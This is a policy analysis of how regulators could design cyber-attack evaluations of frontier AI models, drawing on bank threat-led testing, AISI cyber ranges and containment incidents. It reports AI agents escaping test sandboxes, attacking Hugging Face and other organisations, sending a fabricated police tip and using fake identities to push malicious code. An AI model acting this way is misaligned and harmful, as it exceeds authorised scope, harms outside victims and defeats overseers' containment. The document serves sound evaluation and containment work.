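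The Bank of England combines the results so that readers can't identify individual firms. This also means readers can't tell how many firms lost control of a critical service or how quickly defenders noticed the attack. The findings can't show whether the tests prevent real attacks either, because that would require comparing tested firms with similar untested ones.

The ECB says the tests are three years apart because of the resources and costs involved. At the legal minimums of three testers and 12 weeks, the attack would take 180 working days if all three worked full-time. At $2,000 a day, the rate implied by the salary in Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs, that comes to $360,000, excluding the intelligence work, the planning, the company's own staff and any repairs. The standards don't require all three testers to work full-time, but a large bank may well need a bigger team.

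### Why an AI evaluation needs a fixed defender

A threat-led test measures how well a bank withstands the attacker specified in a scenario. Skilled testers play that attacker, and if they succeed, the bank has a weakness to repair. An AI evaluation instead measures the attacker's capability, but success also depends on the defences, so the evaluator has to keep them the same across tests.

Suppose Heron and its successor, Heron 2, the invented models from earlier sections, have the following chances of reaching patient records:

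| Model | Clinic with old software and no monitoring | Hospital with current software and a security team |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 60% | 10% |
| Heron 2 | 90% | 30% |

Heron 2 has a higher success rate than Heron against both the clinic and the hospital. But if the developer tests Heron on the clinic and Heron 2 on the hospital, it can truthfully report that the success rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent.

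Copying DORA's test into an AI rule would invite this mistake, because real companies differ and change from week to week. Their security staff also learn what to look for after each attack, so the model would face a harder target on its tenth attempt than on its first. A bank can learn a great deal from a single attack, but an evaluator who wants a success rate needs many attempts against the same defences.

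The rule should require the evaluator to specify the defender's software, what its monitoring detects and how it responds to an alarm, and to keep these the same for every model in a comparison. Removing the defences altogether, as in many simulated networks, would also keep conditions the same, but the results would then be of little use for judging the risk to organisations that watch for intruders. As real defences improve, the evaluator can add a stronger defender and keep the old one for comparison with earlier models.

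### Which provisions carry over

The provision most worth copying from the financial rules is that an outside provider proposes the scenarios. The company selects from these proposals, and the authority must approve the resulting report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, the AI developer writes its own scenarios. Under the financial rules' provision, Heron's developer could still choose the scenarios in which it expected the model to do worst, but it could replace the ransomware gang with a bored student only if the provider had proposed the student and the authority agreed.

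A bank's threat intelligence provider studies attackers who might target that bank. An AI model could help attackers anywhere, so the provider would instead study which groups might use such a model and what they would attack. Much of that research would be the same for every developer, so the authority could commission it once and share it. Financial authorities can already supply a general threat report as a starting point for each test.

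The defined objective used in adversary emulation also carries over to AI evaluations. The developer and the authority would agree in advance what counts as success, such as encrypting the dummy patient records on a particular server. The developer couldn't decide afterwards that a model had failed because it controlled only nine machines out of ten, or that the test covered only the first break-in.

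Sign-off before the test is useful because changing a plan is much cheaper than repeating a test. An official who sees only the final report can reject it, but by then the developer has spent the money and may be about to release the model. However, early sign-off requires the authority to have staff who can judge the plan, and an official who approved a weak plan will find it awkward to reject the results.

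Leg-ups would also help in evaluating AI. A model that can't trick an employee into revealing a password scores zero on every later stage. If the tester then supplies a password and records the help, the official learns both that the model failed alone and how far it could get with a human partner.

The limits on testers should also apply to AI evaluations, but they need different enforcement. A bank's test plan lists permitted and forbidden techniques, and testers must not attack systems outside the agreed scope. Contracts, professional reputations and the threat of prosecution help keep human testers within those limits. None of these applied to the agents that left their test environments in July 2026, so an AI rule should also require technical barriers and someone who can stop the run.

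Several other provisions don't fit, at least in their current form:

- A requirement to attack live systems would prevent fair comparisons between models, for the reasons above.
- A three-year interval is too long when developers release new models every few months.
- A 12-week minimum suits human testers. A model can make many attempts in parallel, so the number of weeks says little about how thorough the test was.
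- A test without a pass line makes sense for a bank, which stays open while it repairs its weaknesses. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which result is too dangerous.

Secrecy is still important, although a scripted defender won't become more alert if the test is announced. The model might behave differently if it recognises a test, and a developer that knows the exact network could train the model to fail on it. The rule should therefore keep details of the target from the developer's training staff and remove obvious signs of a test from what the model sees. The authority can still approve the plan.

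### The closest existing AI tests

Irregular's multi-stage scenarios are the closest of its tests to adversary emulation. The company based them on research into real attacks that caused damage. When it introduced them, no model it had tested could solve any of them.

In September 2026, Irregular published results for GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for the scenarios and single tasks are average success rates, and those for the real systems are the share of challenges solved.

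| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Real systems: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems: elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its average success rate was more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models were almost equally good at evasion. One explanation is that the scenarios don't depend much on avoiding detection. If so, they leave out something a bank's test is designed to examine. But the evidence is weak, because there are only 22 single tasks across all three groups, and the evasion tasks may require different skills from the scenarios.

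The difficulty labels also seem not to match how difficult the challenges are for models. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Irregular assigns the labels by predicting each challenge's difficulty, so a rule that set a pass line at "medium" would rely on those predictions.

Irregular doesn't name the attacker behind each scenario or describe any defenders in its results. An official therefore couldn't confirm from the results that the scenarios are adversary emulation, and would have to ask for the attacker profiles, starting positions and monitoring rules.

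Irregular is a commercial evaluator that worked with OpenAI on these tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use its evaluations, so it has a reason to keep them satisfied. It also benefits if people believe older tests are too easy and developers need new ones. An official should want someone else to reproduce the figures, although neither interest shows that they are wrong.

### Methods that human attackers don't use

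An evaluation built around known attackers may miss abilities that are new with AI. A model might be able to read all the source code of a hospital's software in an afternoon or pursue a thousand possible routes at once, which a gang of ten people can't do. If the tester tells the model to proceed as the gang would, the test could exclude the model's most dangerous ability. The ATT&CK catalogue wouldn't help much, because it is based on attacks already observed.

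Financial regulators allow for a milder form of this problem. One scenario in each EU test may concern a future or even fictional threat instead of a known one. TIBER-EU calls this "scenario-X", and the ECB allows it to include methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. The ECB also tells testers to combine the techniques of several attackers rather than simply copy past attacks.

The financial rules allow no more than one such scenario, because their purpose is to prepare a bank for the attackers it probably faces. An AI rule should require at least one, in which the evaluator would give the model an objective and clear boundaries but no method. The other scenarios could still fix the gang's goal, resources and starting position, and let the model suggest how to proceed.

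Irregular's tests on real systems show that open-ended objectives are practical. The evaluators give the model a goal that they can verify, without planting a flaw or prescribing a route. Astra solved 86 of these challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the evaluators had disabled the surrounding sandbox, which a real attacker would usually need a second flaw to escape.

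These discoveries don't yet show that AI has methods of its own. From Irregular's description, Astra corrupted a program's memory and reverse-engineered software, as human experts do. But the evaluators didn't have to know about the flaws beforehand, so the same kind of test could reveal an unfamiliar method if a model had one.

Failure in an open-ended test is harder to interpret, because the target may have had no usable flaw. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by including some targets with a usable flaw that human experts have already found and kept secret. If the model fails on those targets, the official at least knows that the model missed something a person could find.

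## Choosing the target: exercises, simulated networks or live systems

Once evaluators know the attacker, the harm and the objective, they must choose whether the model will attack a puzzle on one computer, a simulated company network or a real one. More realistic targets usually cost more, put more outsiders at risk and are harder to attack twice under the same conditions.

A rule that requires tests on "real systems" could mean tests on commercial software running on the evaluator's own machines, on the working network of an organisation that has agreed to the test, or with unrestricted access to the internet. The table lists these separately.

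| Target | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Danger to outsiders | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated exercise | Low | High | Low | Low | The model has a particular skill |
| Simulated network | Depends on its defences | High | High to build, low to run | Low if the isolation works | The model can combine skills to take over a network like this one |
| Real software on the evaluator's machines | High for the software, low for its surroundings | High | Mostly expert time | Low if the evaluator keeps new flaws secret | The model can exploit a product that people use |
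| A consenting organisation's network | High for that organisation | Low | High | Considerable | The model could break into that organisation at that time |
| Open internet | Highest | Very low | Low at first, possibly enormous later | High | The model can cause harm outside the laboratory, but not how often |

### Isolated exercises

AISI first adapted public hacking-competition challenges and later built its own simulated networks, partly because, according to Ghanem, the challenges were unrealistic and limited in complexity. The new networks were meant to have several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

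Exercises are still useful for explaining a failure. If Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, can't get past the fourth machine in a simulated hospital network, the evaluator can turn that machine's flaw into a separate exercise. If Heron then succeeds, it probably has the skill but lost track of its plan on the network. Exercises take few enough resources to run by the hundred, so a rule could reasonably require them as a supplement to tests of a whole attack.

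### The Last Ones

AISI has experts build its cyber ranges from simulated machines, services and flaws, which they arrange as a sequence of steps.

In "The Last Ones", the designers planted a 32-step route through a weakly defended company network. Because the route is planted, the evaluator knows that a solution exists, so a failure is evidence about the model. The evaluator can also give partial credit and estimate how long a person would need. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the American security firm SpecterOps, advertises "known completion paths" and comparisons with human completion rates.

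A planted route makes the test easier than reality in one respect, because someone has made sure every step is possible. A fixed sequence can also hide what a model can do. In April 2026, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of another AISI range, so its failure there didn't show whether it could complete the other sections.

Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and later in six of ten, but these results did not show how a model would fare against a better-defended network. The Decoder reported in April that AISI planned to test this on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches individual machines for signs of attack) and real-time incident response.

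### Zero Energy

AISI published results from a much harder range, called Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range's aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route through a company network where nobody has deliberately planted one. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

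The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, it has three separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate, management and research use. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and endpoint protection. The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research machines by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance.

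| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI says the models formed hypotheses, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

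As in other open-ended tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone could have meant either that the model was not capable enough or that the network had no usable way through. The two Astra models found a way through, so Sol's failures are evidence about its capabilities.

With twelve successes in twelve runs, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate on this network starts at about 74 per cent. The result doesn't give a success rate for company networks in general, because all twelve runs attacked the same network. One run on each of twelve different networks would estimate that rate better than twelve runs on one.

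### What the Zero Energy results leave open

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them. "Floor" is a fair description of the models' abilities, but not of how often they would succeed against a well-run company, because AISI also lists conditions that made the attack easier than it would be there.

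One such condition was the lack of human defenders. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no security team watched for alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough that an attentive security team might have disconnected the affected machines. The results therefore can't show that the models would get past such a team.

How much the lack of responders on a range matters depends on the victim. Testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gained high-level control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A range without responders may be fairly realistic for an organisation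 like the other one. An evaluator could also record every alert during a run and later ask analysts when they would have intervened. This would be cheaper than staffing a defence for every run, though analysts reading a log may be more attentive than a team on a night shift.

AISI also switched off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that isolates sensitive parts of a machine's memory, because it didn't work well on the range's nested virtual machines (simulated computers running inside others). Credential Guard, which protects login secrets, relies on this feature. The models' objective was to obtain a login secret, so this could be a serious caveat. But Credential Guard protects secrets on individual machines, not the central database of accounts, and the models may have taken a route that it wouldn't have blocked. AISI could find out by repeating the test on physical machines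 with the feature on.

A mistake in the router's configuration had a clearer effect. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models unintentionally started from "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

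The result supports only the weaker claim that the models can take over a hardened network with one serious mistake in it, though that may still be relevant because real companies misconfigure routers too. The mistake went unnoticed through five months of work and a national security agency's review of the design. A rule should probably require someone other than the builder to check the finished range, since a sound design doesn't guarantee that the builder followed it.

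Zero Energy includes no cloud services, although AISI says most organisations use them to manage accounts and security. The results can't show whether leaving them out made the attack easier or harder. A large cloud provider may run better defences than a small company could, but its customers can set up their accounts badly and expose them to the internet. A developer whose risk scenario involves a company that relies on the cloud would need a different range.

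Some of the simplifications made the attack harder. The range has no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in real organisations. Evaluators can partly make up for the missing users with software such as GHOSTS. According to *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026), GHOSTS simulates employees by operating real applications, which produces realistic network traffic. Other simplifications made the attack easier. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the models only had to obtain an administrator's secret, not steal the research, encrypt it or keep their access afterwards.

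The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. One reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at its Critical level. The results fit the part of that level's definition about attacking hardened targets from only a high-level goal, except that the models began further inside the network than a complete attack would.

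### How long a range stays useful

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A rule that named the range as the required test would already need amending.

A range probably costs far more to build than to run. If five people worked on one for five months at the $500,000 annual salary in Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs, their labour would cost about $1 million. That staffing level is invented, and AISI may have spent much more or less. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. It would therefore be wasteful for each developer to build its own range, and developers would be tempted to build easy ones. An authority could instead commission one range and let every developer's model attack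 the same version, which would also make the results comparable.

A range that the best models always solve still has some use. Evaluators can compare time and cost instead of success. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed just over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra did. They can also use the range to see when cheaper or openly available models catch up. Haigh, citing AISI, says openly available models trail the best ones by four to six months, and he expects some with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

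### Real software on the evaluator's machines

An evaluator can install a real browser, database or device in a laboratory and ask the model to break into it. Irregular uses this method for its tests on real systems, and OpenAI's expert test of Astra was similar. The evaluator can test later models on the same version, even after the product's maker has fixed the flaw, so comparisons remain fair.

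This kind of test addresses an important objection to simulated networks, that the evaluator may have chosen unrealistically weak software. A success against a current, properly configured product shows that the model can defeat something many people depend on. But it doesn't show that the model could reach the product inside a hospital, avoid detection or do anything useful afterwards. A simulated network tests more of those abilities, so the two methods work well together.

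The danger comes mainly from the results. A previously unknown flaw in a popular database would be valuable to criminals, so the evaluator has to store the details securely and report the flaw to the database's maker. The official usually needs only enough detail to confirm that the flaw was real.

### Live networks and the need for permission

A consenting organisation can let the model attack its live network, as banks do with human testers in threat-led penetration tests. AISI has done something similar, apparently on its own cloud platform. One model found a five-step attack that would have given an ordinary user access to other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model's tokens cost less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

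The finding is good evidence that models can chain several weaknesses in a real cloud system, an ability Zero Energy could not test. It is little help in estimating a success rate, because the platform's owner would presumably fix the problem before another model could try.

Testing a live network without permission is usually a crime. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to access programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and has no consent from anyone who is. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits various kinds of access "without authorization". Under a 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems, whether conduct is an offence depends partly on whether the owner, another right holder or national law permitted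 it.

Testing a system without the owner's consent can still be legally risky when it is done in good faith. The UK act has no general defence for security researchers. The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't change the statute or prevent the owner of a computer from suing.

A hospital group can therefore authorise an attack on the machines it controls, but not on a supplier's booking system or a doctor's home computer. The permission should list the systems, dates and allowed actions and name someone who can stop the test at any hour. The evaluator should also block connections to any system not on the list, because an agent may follow a link from the hospital to its supplier without detecting that the permission ends there. Even authorised testing can do damage, since an old medical device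 may crash when it is scanned.

A law requiring developers to test "on live systems" would not by itself give them the right to attack anyone's systems. They would have to find volunteers, and organisations that volunteer may have better security than those that don't. A legislature could instead let a public authority order tests on certain organisations, but it would have to justify putting a hospital's patients at risk, for example, to evaluate a developer's product.

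The law is less clear when a test reaches an outside computer by accident. The UK offence requires knowledge of the unauthorised access, which an evaluator who honestly believed that the agent was offline may not have had. Civil claims could still follow, and each publicised accident makes it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

### Tests that reached real organisations in 2026

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that by October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said that models escaped from their test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. These incidents had different causes and need different remedies.

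Agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation at OpenAI escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation was scored. Stronger barriers might have prevented the attack.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, so Anthropic's models could get online without breaking through any barrier. The models' instructions had described an offline simulation. A malicious software package ended up on a security vendor's system and 14 others. Checking the connection before the run could have prevented this.

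AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access when some of them took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This raises the question of whether the exercise needed it. AISI later ran every Zero Energy evaluation without internet access.

Other cases involved an Australian government health portal and US State Department forms. The total number of cases is uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October. The co-founder himself counts over 80 and says about half the incidents reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in the subject because Mitiga sells security services, and the figures depend on what counts as one incident.

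The delays he describes are at least as worrying as the totals. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one that happened in May. An evaluator who can't detect an escape for ten weeks can't honestly claim that earlier tests were contained. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, said in response to such incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

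These accidents provide some evidence about capability, because Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences and nobody had arranged for the attack to succeed. But nobody recorded how many real systems the agents tried or what conditions they faced, so the accidents can't replace a planned test.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives more detail. Several of the recommendations bear directly on the target environment:

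- Give the agent only the access that its task requires, and use the test infrastructure once where possible.
- Block all network connections except those on a strict approved list, and send the approved ones through a monitored gateway.
- Place "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.
- Have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but use AI only where an escape could not harm critical systems.
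- Decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown, such as unintended activity or a broken monitor.
- Keep the model and its environment for investigators, and check that every layer of containment works before restarting.

The agencies also recommend outside auditors and want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. They say operators should expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes. Zero Energy's misconfigured router is an example, although it only gave the models a better position inside the range.

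The practices caution against relying only on AI systems to supervise agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that AI companies relied almost entirely on them because the tests produce more data than people can read. A strict list of approved connections partly avoids this problem, since it can block a forbidden connection without anyone interpreting what the agent is doing.

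A drafter who turns the practices into binding rules should change the central definition, "control incident", which requires significant "uninstructed" actions by the agent. If a malicious web page tricks a model under test into attacking a hospital, the agencies treat the attack as instructed, so it would not count. The definition may also exclude a case where operators tell an agent to attack a simulated company and a wrong connection leads it to attack a real one. Since the harm to the hospital is the same whoever gave the instruction, a rule on cyber evaluations could cover any unauthorised effect on a system outside the agreed target.

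The practices also focus on the organisation running the test, which should meet existing reporting duties and share details with the government voluntarily, and with the public where appropriate. The TechRadar article objects that victims fall outside the document's intended audience. A binding rule could add a deadline for telling the affected organisation, which needs the information sooner than the public does.

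### Whether a rule should require live access

The argument for requiring live access is that every simulation leaves something out, and the evaluator may not know what. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026), the UK's technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC wrote that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of the real world. But they were describing a programme to try frontier models in government cyber defence, and a model that fails while helping defenders does much less damage than one that successfully attacks them.

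The objections to a general requirement are stronger for an attack test. Developers would need permission that they can't compel anyone to give, and officials couldn't compare results from different organisations. The 2026 evaluations also caused real breaches, even where the evaluators were trying to stay inside a laboratory. Open internet access should therefore never be compulsory, and a rule should forbid it unless the evaluator can explain why a recorded copy or a short list of approved sites would not be enough.

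Some risks that seem to require live internet access can be studied in simulation. In its July incident, AISI saw an agent use invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting malicious code. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI has since tested the model on simulated open-source projects, where it also created fake identities and submitted malicious code. The simulations touched no real systems and measured how often the model attacked, which the July incident could not. They also helped check OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

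The most defensible default is to test on a substitute for the real target and justify the choice. The evaluator would use a simulated network and, where the risk scenario depends on particular products, real software in a laboratory. For each important difference from the real target, the evaluator would state whether it makes the attack easier or harder and give the evidence. AISI's list of caveats is a good model for the first of these. Writing only that "real networks have more users" would not be enough, because the official would have to guess the effect.

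A hospital group could also let the evaluator build a copy of its network, with the same software, settings and old machines but invented patient records. This would capture much of the clutter missing from Zero Energy without endangering patients. The copy would still lack the hospital's staff and outside suppliers, and it would need its own protection because it would show a real attacker how the hospital's network is set up.

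A rule should still permit tests on consenting organisations, because they are needed to find out how well exercises and simulated networks predict results on live systems. Suppose Heron takes over eight of ten copied hospital networks, but only two when the same ten hospitals authorise an attack on their live systems. The copies would overstate the risk by a factor of four for hospitals of that kind, perhaps because the hospitals have good security teams. An authority could pay for a few such comparisons and publish the combined results, which developers could cite instead of making a new argument about realism each time. A large and unpredictable gap between copied and live results would greatly strengthen the case for requiring some live tests.

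## Setting the operator conditions

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, in all twelve of its runs. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security, so a cap of 50 million would probably have turned at least half of those successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have left it with at most five of its eleven successes.

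A rule can set five operator conditions: who directs the model, which tools and scaffold it gets, how much computing power and time it may use, how many attempts it makes, and whether its safeguards are on. The right settings depend on what the official wants to know.

| What the official wants to know | Who directs the model | Safeguards | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model could do for a capable group that stole it or got round its protections | Nobody, then an expert | Off | Raised until more stops helping |
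| What the released product could do for an amateur | People without security training | On | What an ordinary customer can afford |
| How well the safeguards hold | Experts trying to get past them | On | Enough for sustained attempts |
| Whether the model exceeds its instructions when left alone | Nobody, after an ordinary instruction | As in the planned use | As in the planned use |

A reassuring answer in one row is weak evidence about the others.

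### Who directs the model

The cheapest option is to give the model an objective and no further human help. But a model that gets stuck may need only one sentence of advice from an expert, so failing without help doesn't show that the model is useless to people.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of the participants could use AI models. The exercises included three complete attack chains. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, so chance could explain them.

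This trial was too small to show that AI barely helps attackers, though a developer might cite it as proof. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the margin of error on the difference between groups of that size can reach 22 percentage points either way. A trial could need about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points. A rule that requires an uplift study should therefore make the developer state the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.

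The participants used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. No published trial of this kind appears to have used a 2026 model. The closest equivalent is a re-test in which RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

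RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but RAND did not test it on novices. The re-test changed the model, the software around it and the person in charge at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, a trial of people questioning a chatbot was out of date within months. A rule should let participants use the best commercially available agent, whatever form it takes.

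It is also unclear who gains most from AI. In the trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical participants, but a hacking competition called NeuroGrid suggests the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted up to 36 challenges over 72 hours. The organiser, Hack The Box, found that the AI teams' advantage peaked at 3.89 times on medium-difficulty tasks and fell to 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent of teams. It warns that beginners may lack the knowledge to direct an AI or check its output. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, also reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams.

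Teams in the competition chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or motivated from the start. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so it may have a commercial interest in the results. Because the evidence is mixed, a drafter can't assume that testing one skill level covers the others.

### Tools and scaffold

For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a company-style network, issuing commands one at a time with no additional scaffolding. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80 on the firm's index, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. The firm then combined a Claude Sonnet model with an attack scaffold and found that it "rivaled" Mythos. If so, a scaffold can make up for most of the difference between a middling model and the best one.

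This evidence is weaker than it seems because Booz Allen published neither a score for the combination nor the number of repeats, so an official can't tell how close the results were. The firm is also a contractor that works on cyber defence and urges the US government to invest in AI for attack and defence. Its later edition adds newer models and revises some rankings. The direction of the effect is still believable because RAND's re-test also found that an agent with tools did far better than people with chatbots had.

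The result also depends on what the model can access. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. GPT-5.5 was better at attacking websites without their source code than GPT-5 was with it. Interacting with the running site helped the models more than reading its code. An evaluator who supplies only the code might therefore judge a model harmless even though it would be useful to an outside attacker, who can usually reach the site but not the code.

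The way several agents work together is another part of the scaffold. In Anthropic research that Johnson describes, agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million. The agents that shared information thus found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities using about four times as many tokens. An evaluator who tests only one agent at a time would miss this difference.

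A rule can require two sets of runs rather than name the best scaffold, since a better one may appear within a month. In the first set, every model uses the same simple scaffold, which makes the comparison fair. In the second, the evaluator adapts the scaffold to each model and records how much effort that took. The second set comes closer to measuring each model's real limit, but it favours whichever model the evaluator worked on most.

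### Computing budget and time

Small token budgets were reasonable for older models, which got stuck early and gained little from extra tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. For example, if each doubling added five percentage points, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 22 points, and raising it again to a billion would add another 22.

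The token budget also changes the length of task a model seems able to handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, before the best models' success rate falls below 80 per cent. This length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI put the longest task in its set at 12 hours. Progress also looks faster with the larger budget. The Decoder reports that the length doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. An authority that relies on small-budget tests may therefore review its rule too late.

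#### When to stop raising the budget

An evaluator can't raise the compute budget indefinitely, so a rule needs a stopping point. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) offer one in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They use the difference between the success rates at the full budget and at half of it to estimate how much a tenfold increase in budget would add. If the estimated gain is less than one percentage point, they treat the model's success rate as having levelled off.

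They applied this test to ten models on 71 hacking-competition exercises, with five runs per exercise and a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the cap. But one point is a very low threshold, since each model made 355 runs and two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to count as "still improving". A drafter might prefer a threshold of five points, which would take about six successes in the second half.

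A success rate that levels off as the token budget grows doesn't always mean the evaluator has found the model's limit. On AISI's longest exercises, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time with only 2.5 million tokens, so the exercises were too easy to show what a larger budget would add. In other fields, more computing may not help much. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the budget and gained 0.3 points. An official should therefore ask for the success rate at several budgets, and for harder tasks if a model is already near 100 per cent.

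#### One long attempt or several short ones

A rule that sets only a total token budget lets the developer lower the score by splitting the budget into attempts too small to succeed. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" on less than 30 million tokens. With a total of 100 million, ten attempts of 10 million each would, on that evidence, never succeed, while three attempts of 33 million might. The rule should therefore also set a minimum budget for each attempt.

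If an evaluation has a time limit in hours, its result depends partly on how fast the developer's computers run the model, and a slow connection could make the model look weaker than it is. It is safer to limit tokens or money and let the run take as long as it needs, unless the attacker in the scenario has a deadline.

#### What a success costs

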